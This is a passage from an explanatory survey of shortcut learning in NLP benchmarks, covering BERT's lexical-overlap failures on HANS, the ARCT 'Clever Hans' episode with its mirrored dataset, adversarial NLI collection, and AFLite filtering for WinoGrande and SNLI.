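| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model that guessed would score about 50% in every HANS column, but these models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT's average over the six columns is about 55%, which looks like guessing. Only splitting the results by label shows that BERT was following a rule.

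BERT's few successes came from particular templates. It got 39% on non-entailed conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on subject-object swaps, such as the judge and lawyer example in the table of heuristics. But BERT also answered "non-entailment" on 23% of the conjunction items where entailment was correct, so the 39% was partly due to a greater reluctance to answer "entailment" when a sentence contained "and".

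### How people did

Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists who did not know about the project averaged 97%. The crowd workers' score is low compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman measured for the same population on MultiNLI, even though McCoy and colleagues had discarded 105 of their 200 participants for missing simple control questions. Some of the sentences are hard for people too. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

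But the crowd workers' errors did not follow the heuristics. They got 75% right when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, while BERT scored about 97% and 12%. Anyone relying on word overlap would do much better on the entailment examples. A few templates could still mislead people in the same way as the violin sentence, but the averages rule out a general habit of answering "entailment".

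### Architecture or training data

The models might have failed because of their design or because MultiNLI lacks the information they needed to do better. SPINN provides some evidence that design matters. It was trained on the same examples as DAM and ESIM but did better on non-entailed subsequences and constituents, so the data must contain some information that its parse trees helped it use. The advantage is small, though, and SPINN did slightly worse than the others on entailed constituents.

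For BERT, the evidence points more to the training data. Goldberg found in 2019 that the same version of BERT was good at predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural, which requires telling the subject of a sentence from its object. Yet it got 0% on subject-object swaps. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MultiNLI how to use it for inference.

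If models adopt the lexical overlap heuristic because of their training data, better data should fix the problem. McCoy et al. (2019) added 30,000 new examples made from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. DAM still scored only 26% on non-entailed lexical overlap examples because it ignores word order and so cannot tell a verb's subject from its object.

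To check whether BERT had just memorized the templates, McCoy and colleagues retrained it several times, each time leaving out six templates and then testing it on those six.

| Template left out of the added data | Correct answer | BERT trained on MultiNLI only | BERT with the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Relative clause after the subject (a secretary who admires a senator sees an actor; does the senator see the actor?) | non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
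| Clause after a word like "unless" | non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Clause after a word like "because" | entailment | 100% | 3% |
| Conjunction | non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
| Passive | entailment | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows are real successes, since BERT applied what it had learned to constructions missing from the added data. The rows for "unless" and "because", which come from the same run, together show that BERT had only changed its default answer. It now labeled nearly every clause of this type as non-entailed, including "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran". BERT failed on the passives for a similar reason. The added data still contained non-entailed passives, so it may have learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

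The repair also transferred only partly to a test by Dasgupta and colleagues that uses comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On items where word overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspected this was because most sentences in HANS are short.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used much smaller additions to the training data to find out what BERT was missing. If BERT already represents grammar but hasn't learned to connect it with inference, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and they should help with other constructions too. If BERT lacks that grammatical information, it should need many examples of each construction.

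They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." They labelled all the pairs neutral, although this is sometimes wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" entails "The seller met the buyer." Adding 1,215 of these pairs raised BERT's average accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items from 28% to 73%, while its MultiNLI score stayed at 84%. Adding about 400 pairs was nearly as effective.

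Accuracy also improved on non-entailed items with other constructions, rising from 33% to 83% for relative clauses and from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases. This suggests that BERT mostly had the information it needed for these items but had failed to use it. But accuracy on passives rose only from 1% to 13%, and most subsequence items improved little, so BERT may have lacked the information for these. Accuracy also fell on lexical overlap items where entailment was correct, so part of the gain may have come from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often.

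Removing one shortcut can make a model more robust overall but cause new errors on some kinds of item. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simplified model that adds up evidence from the intended feature and from several shortcuts. Suppose the intended feature counts for 1 and two shortcuts count for 2 each. On an item where one shortcut is misleading and the other happens to be right, the total is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and the model answers correctly. If training removes the shortcut that was right, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the model answers incorrectly. Removing it still improves the worst case, in which both shortcuts mislead, from −3 to −1.

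### A hundred runs of BERT

The original HANS scores came from one trained copy of each model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test items | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
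|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| All non-entailed lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All non-entailed subsequences | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All non-entailed constituents | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The original paper's scores of 0% on subject-object swaps and 39% on conjunctions were therefore partly a matter of luck, and another run could have given very different figures. But every run showed the same general failure. The best run got only 55% on non-entailed lexical overlap examples, and none got above 24% on either of the other two kinds.

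The runs were also consistent on individual MultiNLI items, with all 100 classifying the same 6,526 of the 9,815 development items correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels. In others, the premise and hypothesis share many words, but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. In the premise of one such item, a character leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses.

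McCoy, Min and Linzen think that many different settings of the network's weights fit MultiNLI about equally well, so chance decides which one a run ends up with. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) discusses a later finding that fits this explanation. Juneja and colleagues (2022) grouped the 100 runs by whether a path of low error connects their weights, and the groups essentially matched the split between runs that did relatively well on lexical overlap and runs that failed badly.

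The variation also makes comparisons between models unreliable. If a researcher trains two models once each and one scores 30 points higher on subject-object swaps, the difference may come from the order of the training examples.

### The training examples that matter

Models with better pre-training did better on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tried to find out why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, averaging five runs of each model.

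| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, both labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

One might suppose that the larger models had picked up a general resistance to shortcuts from all the text they had read. Tu and colleagues found that they depended on a small number of counterexamples in MultiNLI. By their count, 727 non-entailed training examples have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because they matched words more strictly.)

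To test this, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed training examples, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed about 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

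The types of counterexamples also explain where the models improved. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the lexical overlap type, and BERT-base did best on that part of HANS. Counting both labels, it scored 76% on lexical overlap, 59% on constituents and 53% on subsequences.

Models learn from these rare examples slowly. BERT's MultiNLI accuracy stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on the standard test set levels off, so their models rely more on the shortcut than they would after longer training.

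### Fine-tuned models in 2026

The original result still holds for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI three times and got an average of 52.4% on HANS. On non-entailed items, the model scored 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. The 52.4% average is lower than Tu and colleagues' 62.5%, and shorter training may be part of the reason. Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes through the data in batches of 32 examples, while Ravuru and Srivastava trained for at most five in batches of 1,024. RoBERTa-base, by contrast, scored 74.5%, almost exactly what Tu and colleagues had found, though it got only 30% on non-entailed subsequences.

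Ravuru and Srivastava also tried several ways of retraining the models to rely less on such cues. The method that worked best on HANS adjusted the weight of each training example and trained BERT alongside a simple model given only the cues, so that BERT gained less by learning them. This raised BERT's HANS score to 65.0% and lowered its MultiNLI score by at most 1.2 points.

Language models with more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base can show the same pattern after fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such models from 2024, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small part of MultiNLI.

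| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

These models did no better on the non-entailed half than RoBERTa-base, which averaged about 50% after training on all of MultiNLI. The findings of Tu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a small part of MultiNLI contains very few counterexamples. Gao and colleagues then changed the training to also reward answers consistent with a written description of the right approach and penalize those consistent with a description of the misleading one. Scores on non-entailed items rose to 47.5% and 50.3%.

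Large language models that are only prompted have not been fine-tuned on thousands of MultiNLI examples in which word overlap predicts entailment.

### What a challenge set can show

A score far below chance is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a model that simply couldn't handle the sentences would get about half of them right. But it does not show how much the shortcut contributed to the model's ordinary benchmark score. McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419 MultiNLI training examples (0.6%) in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. If the proportion is similar in the test set, the strict form of the heuristic could have determined very few of BERT's answers there.

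A looser form, in which more overlap makes "entailment" more likely, could have affected many more. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on ordinary MultiNLI items. They had one language model reword the sentences to reduce the overlap without changing the correct label, and another check the result. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 accepted edits had kept the label. With less overlap, both BERT and RoBERTa gave "entailment" a lower probability, so both were using overlap as a cue. RoBERTa had still classified 80.5% of the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS correctly, which shows that a model can use the cue to some extent and still be right in most of the cases where it is misleading.

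The same experiment suggests that a model may not use a cue that is present in the data. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are about ten times higher when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", but Ravuru and Srivastava found no clear sign that either model used this cue. They had only 27 edited pairs for it, so they could have missed a small effect.

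A high score on a challenge set is harder to interpret than a very low one. HANS has only 30 templates, and when Tu and colleagues trained models on some of its items, all the models quickly reached 100% on the rest. The researchers compared this with PAWS, a challenge set for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A rule based on shared words also fails on PAWS, which pairs questions such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" with the same question after "smart" and "dumb" are exchanged. But people checked each PAWS sentence, and the sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS. Even after training on nearly 12,000 PAWS items, the models had difficulty reaching 90%.

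Progress on HANS did not carry over to PAWS. RoBERTa-large got 77.1% on HANS after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, but only 39.5% on PAWS after fine-tuning on a large collection of question pairs from Quora. That collection contains only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS type, and Tu and colleagues think that such complicated sentences take many more examples to learn.

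## BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

The most widely reported example of shortcut learning came in July 2019, from a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT had come within three points of the average person at picking out the unstated assumption in an argument. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) altered the test so that the wording of the answers no longer helped, and the accuracy of BERT's best run fell from 77% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. They concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". The evidence supports this conclusion for the models they trained, but gives weaker support for conclusions about what BERT could learn.

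### Choosing the missing assumption

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built the test from readers' comments on the debate pages of the New York Times. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the assumption that connects a reason to a claim, which people usually leave unsaid. Niven and Kao give this example:

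| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Wrong warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google |

If every other search engine led back to Google, people would have no real choice, and the same reason would support the opposite claim. Habernal and colleagues designed all the items to work this way. Crowd workers wrote the wrong warrant first. Given a real reason and the opposite of the commenter's claim, they had to invent an assumption connecting the two. Workers then changed that sentence as little as possible to make it support the original claim. In a debate about declawing cats, "most house cats don't face enemies" became "most house cats face enemies".

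The finished dataset had 1,970 items. Habernal and colleagues used the 1,210 from 2011–2015 for training, the 316 from 2016 for tuning and the 444 from 2017 for testing, to limit how much a system could gain from having seen the same topics in training.

They also gave ten questions each to 173 people, who averaged 79.8%. Familiarity with the topic made no clear difference, but training in logic or argumentation did, and people with extensive training averaged 90.9%. (Niven and Kao call 79.8% the score of untrained people, but it is the average for all 173.) The best neural network that Habernal and colleagues tried got 56%. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, 2018) describes a competition between 21 systems, many of which hardly beat guessing. The winner scored 71.2%, and according to Niven and Kao no other system passed 60%.

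### Twenty runs of BERT

Niven and Kao fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on the 1,210 training items. The model scored each of the two warrants separately, with the reason and claim included in the input both times, and its answer was the warrant with the higher score.

They did this 20 times with different random seeds. The best run scored 77.0%, but the median was 71.2%, no better than the winner of the 2018 competition. Five runs failed to learn even the training data properly and ended up near chance, a problem BERT's developers had already noticed on small datasets. The three-point gap is therefore between the best of 20 runs and an average person. The high score was repeatable. *Probing Neural Network Understanding of Natural Language Arguments*, the notes that accompany Niven and Kao's (2019) code, describes a rerun after they fixed a bug in the random seeds. The best run then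 reached 77.5% and the median was 69.0%.

BERT's 77% accuracy surprised Niven and Kao. To solve the Google item, a model has to know that Google is a search engine, and how redirection and consumer choice bear on whether something is a monopoly. The training data doesn't supply this knowledge, so they looked for an easier way BERT could be getting the answers.

### Productivity and coverage

They looked for words and pairs of neighbouring words that were more common in the correct warrants, and used three measures to judge how useful each cue *k* could be. Its applicability, α, is the number of items in which it occurs in one warrant but not in the other. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant containing it is correct. Its coverage, ξ, is its applicability divided by the total number of items, *n*:

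$$\pi_k = \frac{\text{applicable items where the warrant with } k \text{ is correct}}{\alpha_k} \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

A cue is somewhat useful if its productivity is above 50%, because each item has two warrants to choose from. The strongest cue was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. Only one of the warrants contained "not" in about 1,260 of the 1,970 items, and that warrant was the correct one in about 770 of them.

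The cue probably comes from the order in which the workers wrote the warrants. The quickest way to turn a wrong warrant into a right one is often to insert "not". Sometimes deleting a "not" is quicker, as in the house cats example, which makes the cue less reliable.

A model that follows the cue wherever it applies, and guesses elsewhere, has an expected accuracy of

$$\xi\,\pi + \frac{1 - \xi}{2}$$

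For "not" on the whole dataset, this is 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.18, or about 57%. The last column of the table gives the result of the same formula for each part of the data.

| Part of the data | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy from following "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Validation | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57% |

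On the test set of 444 items, where BERT got its 77%, following the cue "not" would give only about seven more correct answers than guessing. BERT's best run gave 120 more than guessing. Niven and Kao note that "not" is only one of many cues, and mention "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", but they do not show which cues BERT used on the test items.

Habernal and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they built the dataset. They tried a simple language model that used only the two warrants and chose the less fluent one, on the theory that an edited sentence reads less smoothly than the original. It got 61.7% of the tuning items right but exactly 50% of the test items.

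### Training without the claim or the reason

Niven and Kao then retrained BERT with parts of each item missing. A warrant has no argument to complete without both a claim and a reason, so they expected a model that understood the task to do badly.

| What BERT was given | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
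| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

Their main argument uses the last column. BERT scored 71% from the warrants alone, six points below its full score of 77%. Adding the reason raised the score by about four points, and adding the claim raised it by about two. They concluded that cues accounted for BERT's entire score, since these gains add up to the missing six points.

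The sum is correct, since 17 and 9 extra test items make up the 26 that separate 71.2% from 77.0%. But the two gains can't necessarily be added together, because the reason and the claim might have helped with some of the same items. The result also depends on using the best runs. By the medians, adding the reason lowers the score by 10 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17, and combining those changes in the same way would give BERT a score of 40% on the complete item. Many of these runs probably failed to train. The medians do support a simpler version of the argument, that a typical run with only the warrants came within four points of a typical run with the complete item.

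Accidental wording also probably does not explain everything BERT gained from incomplete items. A person could pick the correct warrant in that example just by knowing that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The reason can help legitimately too, because Habernal and colleagues kept only reasons from which workers could tell which side the commenter was on. Someone who reads that cats need their claws for defence, for example, can guess the missing claim. Niven and Kao did not test people on incomplete items, so the share of the 71% that comes from such guesses is unknown. A simple classifier that ignored word order averaged only 57% on the warrants alone, so BERT must have used more than the presence of particular words.

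### The mirrored dataset

Niven and Kao cancelled the cues in the warrants by copying each item, negating the claim and making the other warrant the correct one. This was possible because the wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim. In the copy of the Google item, the reason is the same, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Niven and Kao called the originals and copies together an adversarial dataset. Heinzerling objected in The Gradient that "adversarial" usually refers to items that mislead a model, whereas these only make the cues uninformative, and that "mirrored" describes the dataset better.

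A model that ignores the claim receives the same text in the original and in the copy, so it gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. It scores 50% whatever it has learned about the warrants or about combinations of reasons and warrants.

Mirroring does not remove cues that combine the claim with a warrant. In the original Google item, the claim and the correct warrant both contain a negation, and in the mirrored copy neither does. A model that matched negated claims with negated warrants, and other claims with other warrants, would get both items right without using any information about search engines.

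On the mirrored test set, BERT had a mean accuracy of 50.4%, a median of 50.5% and a best run of 53.3%. According to the paper, Niven and Kao retrained BERT on mirrored data for this experiment. If so, BERT trained on 2,420 examples in which the warrants alone were useless for predicting the answer, and still learned almost nothing from them.

Niven and Kao correct this in the notes with their code. The training data had kept the original claims, and they had only added copies with the warrants swapped. If they swapped warrants as Habernal and colleagues had when doubling their own training data, each copy listed the same two warrants in the opposite order and changed the answer key to match. BERT scored each warrant separately, so these copies would have taught it nothing new, and "not" would have remained as good a cue in training as before. BERT would then have scored about 50% because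 it had learned cues that cancel out on the mirrored test. The result would show that the original data had not taught BERT to use the claim properly, but not what it could learn from data that paired the same warrants with both claims.

### Whether BERT had learned nothing

As with the NLI models that Srikanth and Rudinger tested, the runs with missing parts cannot show what BERT did with complete items. The mirrored test is better evidence because it changes only the claim. A model that had learned how claims and warrants fit together would switch to the other warrant more often than not. Niven and Kao also report that models trained and tuned on the original data did worse than chance on the mirrored set, though they give no figures. Unfamiliar claims are unlikely to explain this, because most of the negated claims for the validation and test items already appeared elsewhere in the dataset.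 Some of the mirrored arguments may be weak, since they depend on assumptions that workers invented for a side the commenter had not taken, but Habernal and colleagues had asked workers to rate how logical these were and dropped the lowest-rated 30%. The conclusion that BERT fine-tuned on these 1,210 examples had not learned the task is therefore well supported.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the same kind of model without fine-tuning, so it could not learn the dataset's cues. They put each warrant into a sentence with the reason and the claim and checked which version the model assigned the higher probability. The larger BERT was correct on 47.7% of the original items and 51.7% of the mirrored ones, so its pre-training did not help it here. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better, with 54.3% and 59.9%.

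RoBERTa did much better after fine-tuning. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, trained it on a mirrored version with 2,420 training items, in which no common word or word pair still favoured the correct warrant. It averaged 81.5% over five runs, slightly above the human average of 79.8% on the original test. Mirroring therefore did not make the task impossible for a model of this kind and size.

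Branco and colleagues did not take this as evidence of reasoning. RoBERTa scored 50% when trained without the claim, as it must on mirrored data, but it still scored 78.5% when trained without the reason, compared with 83.1% for the complete item. They regarded this as a strong sign of a shortcut. When they used a program that replaced words with near-synonyms to find versions RoBERTa got wrong, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to about 48%. They ruled out contamination because no test item shared a 13-word sequence with the pre-training data they searched. Niven and Kao had warned, in the notes with their code, that cues across claims and warrants remained.

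But people could often pick the correct warrant without the reason too. Given only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly, most readers would pick the warrant that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The 78.5% score could come from matching patterns of negation, from understanding what would make something a monopoly, or from some of each. Branco and colleagues found no single words or word pairs that could explain it, so they suggested that more complicated cues were responsible.

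Niven and Kao had expected stronger models to use subtler cues. BERT relied on "not" for a smaller share of the items it found easy than the two simpler models did for theirs. Niven and Kao inferred that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and rely on something else. If this is right, counting words becomes less useful as models improve, because a strong model may use a combination of features that no one has thought to count.

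The task is still in use. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 46 argumentation tasks for large language models. The paper cites the dataset of Habernal and colleagues, not the mirrored version, and its list of tasks gives the input as a claim and two warrants, without the reason for the claim. A model that is only prompted cannot learn the dataset's cues from 1,210 training items as BERT did, though it may still be able to guess which warrant is true.

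### The "Clever Hans moment"

The paper reached readers outside the field within weeks. In *Has BERT Been Cheating?*, published on 24 July 2019, the AI news site Synced wrote that always choosing the warrant with "not" would give 61% accuracy across the dataset. That figure is the cue's productivity, which excludes the 36% of items where the cue doesn't apply. Accuracy across the whole dataset is about 57%, and on the test set it is barely above chance. The article also quoted David Ha, a Google researcher, who thought that what BERT learns is still useful for many applications and welcomed such papers as reminders of its limits.

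Heinzerling's essay in The Gradient said that natural language processing (NLP) had reached its "Clever Hans moment", which became the lasting name for the episode. He argued that a model that relies on a few words such as "not", "is" and "do" understands nothing about argumentation. Most people would agree, but the paper had not shown that a few words could explain BERT's test score. He concluded that researchers should assume a successful model has learned nothing useful until somebody shows otherwise, though he did not think large models were useless.

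Most of the essay is about how to build better tests. Heinzerling suggested that researchers check a new dataset by removing parts of the input, shuffling the words, assigning random labels, or replacing nouns and verbs with random ones. If a model's score hardly changes, the dataset probably allows a shortcut. He also wanted new datasets to go through a public trial period, during which researchers would report scores on the dataset without claiming that a model can do the task.

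In October, Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* described the result, the comparison with the horse, and the HANS experiments for general readers. By then, five systems that used or extended BERT had passed the human score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that Samuel Bowman had helped create. Bowman told the magazine that GLUE's data contained many shortcuts, but that no single trick would solve all of it. He thought BERT had "really learned something substantial about language", though it did not understand English in a comprehensive and robust way.

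Heinzerling also worked with Kavumba, Inoue and others to look for such cues in COPA, a benchmark that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, they found that some words were more common in the right answers, and they gave evidence that BERT used them. They then extended the dataset to balance these words between right and wrong answers.

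## Adversarial NLI and the attempts to build tests without cues

Extra training examples, like those McCoy and colleagues made from the HANS templates, can correct a shortcut that researchers already know about. With *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to build a test without knowing the shortcuts in advance. They paid crowd workers to write items that a strong model of the time would get wrong. They reasoned that if a model relies on a shortcut, people can exploit it to write items that fool the model, and the shortcut will give the wrong answer on those items.

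### Three rounds of trying to fool a model

Each writer received a label and a short passage as the premise, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model assigned to each label. Writers had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds, and earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

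One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the story, but the model labeled it "neutral".

Two other workers then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model. If they disagreed, a third broke the tie, and Nie and colleagues discarded items that stayed in dispute. In the second and third rounds, workers confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. In the other cases, the writer may have been wrong or the correct label may have been unclear.

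After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the older data and the new items, then used that model as the next target. The training sets include items that the target model got right, but the test sets contain only its confirmed errors.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its NLI training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | the same, plus FEVER (claims paired with evidence) and round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
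| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3, writers tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds, and a randomly chosen one classified each attempt. This kept writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%.

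### Old cues and new ones

The test sets have equal numbers of each label, so guessing gives about 33%.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, target of round 1 | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, target of round 2 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, target of round 3 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on all the data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
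| The same, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

BERT scored zero in round 1 because the test consists of items that BERT got wrong, so the score doesn't measure how hard the items are. RoBERTa's scores in the fourth row are more informative. Even after training on all three rounds, it got fewer than half of the items in rounds 2 and 3 right. These scores come from fine-tuned models from 2019, and researchers have since tested large language models on the same items.

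Nie and colleagues describe the hypothesis-only scores as poor. The scores are low compared with the 71.4% that the same model got on SNLI, but well above chance. In rounds 2 and 3, adding the premise raised RoBERTa's score by only 2.6 and 1.6 points, which could be chance on tests of this size. RoBERTa may still have got different items right with the premise than without it, so the similar scores don't prove that the full model ignored the premise. Nie and colleagues considered whether bad training data might explain the low scores, but RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MultiNLI. They concluded that the test items were too hard for the models of the time.

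ANLI removed the old cues. RoBERTa trained on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. But when trained on only the hypotheses from ANLI, it scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%, so the writers had left new cues. These scores may have fallen after round 1 because later target models had been trained on the earlier rounds, which forced writers to avoid the cues they had left before.

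Training on ANLI helped with some kinds of problems. On a separate set of problems about numbers, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6%. That fits round 1 of ANLI, where 38% of sampled items required reasoning about quantities, dates or ages. But on the Hard part of SNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues built from items that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, RoBERTa scored 84.7% with ANLI training and 84.5% without it. The best system of 2018 had scored 72.7%, so nearly all of the improvement since then came from a better model and more non-adversarial data.

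### Filtering out the easy items

A cheaper method is to collect items in the usual way and have a program discard the easy ones. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) did this for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. By 2019, models were scoring about 90% on a variant of this test.

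Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 new problems in such pairs, and a program called AFLite filtered them. AFLite uses a version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a small sample, to turn each problem into a list of numbers. It then trains 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random 10,000 problems, and tests each classifier on the rest. Among the problems that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time, it removes the 500 they got right most often. It repeats the training and removal until fewer than 500 problems qualify.

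The filter left 12,282 problems. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test portion, compared with 94.0% for people. A version given only the words near the pronoun's position scored 50.0%, the same as guessing.

Some of the patterns AFLite found are hard to call accidental. In one discarded pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a bias because a model can match the positive word "loved" with the positive word "exciting". But a person would also use the connection between loving something and finding it exciting to work out what "them" refers to.

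The discarded problems were also useful for training. RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 problems from the unfiltered collection, but performed only at chance after training on the 9,248 filtered ones. The filtered set was almost as large, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

WinoGrande didn't stay difficult for long. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that the UNICORN system had reached 91.2%, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If that judgement is right, the filter had left shortcuts that stronger models could find. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt.

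Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI and retrained the models on what remained.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on the original test after training on a random sample of the same size. Filtering also made the training data more useful for some purposes. After training on data from a milder filter, RoBERTa got 46% of the non-entailed subsequence items in HANS right, compared with 28% after training on all of SNLI.

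However, filtering with AFLite left a larger share of items that people find difficult or dispute. Individual annotators disagreed with the correct label on about 12% of the original items and 22% of the filtered ones. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may also remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

### Small edits by experts

Contrast sets keep the original test items and add close variants. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a dataset's creators make small changes to its test items, usually ones that change the correct answer. In one example, the statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face in a picture becomes false if "three" replaces "two" or "cats" replaces "chow dogs". Most of the wording stays the same, so any cues in it now point to the wrong answer.

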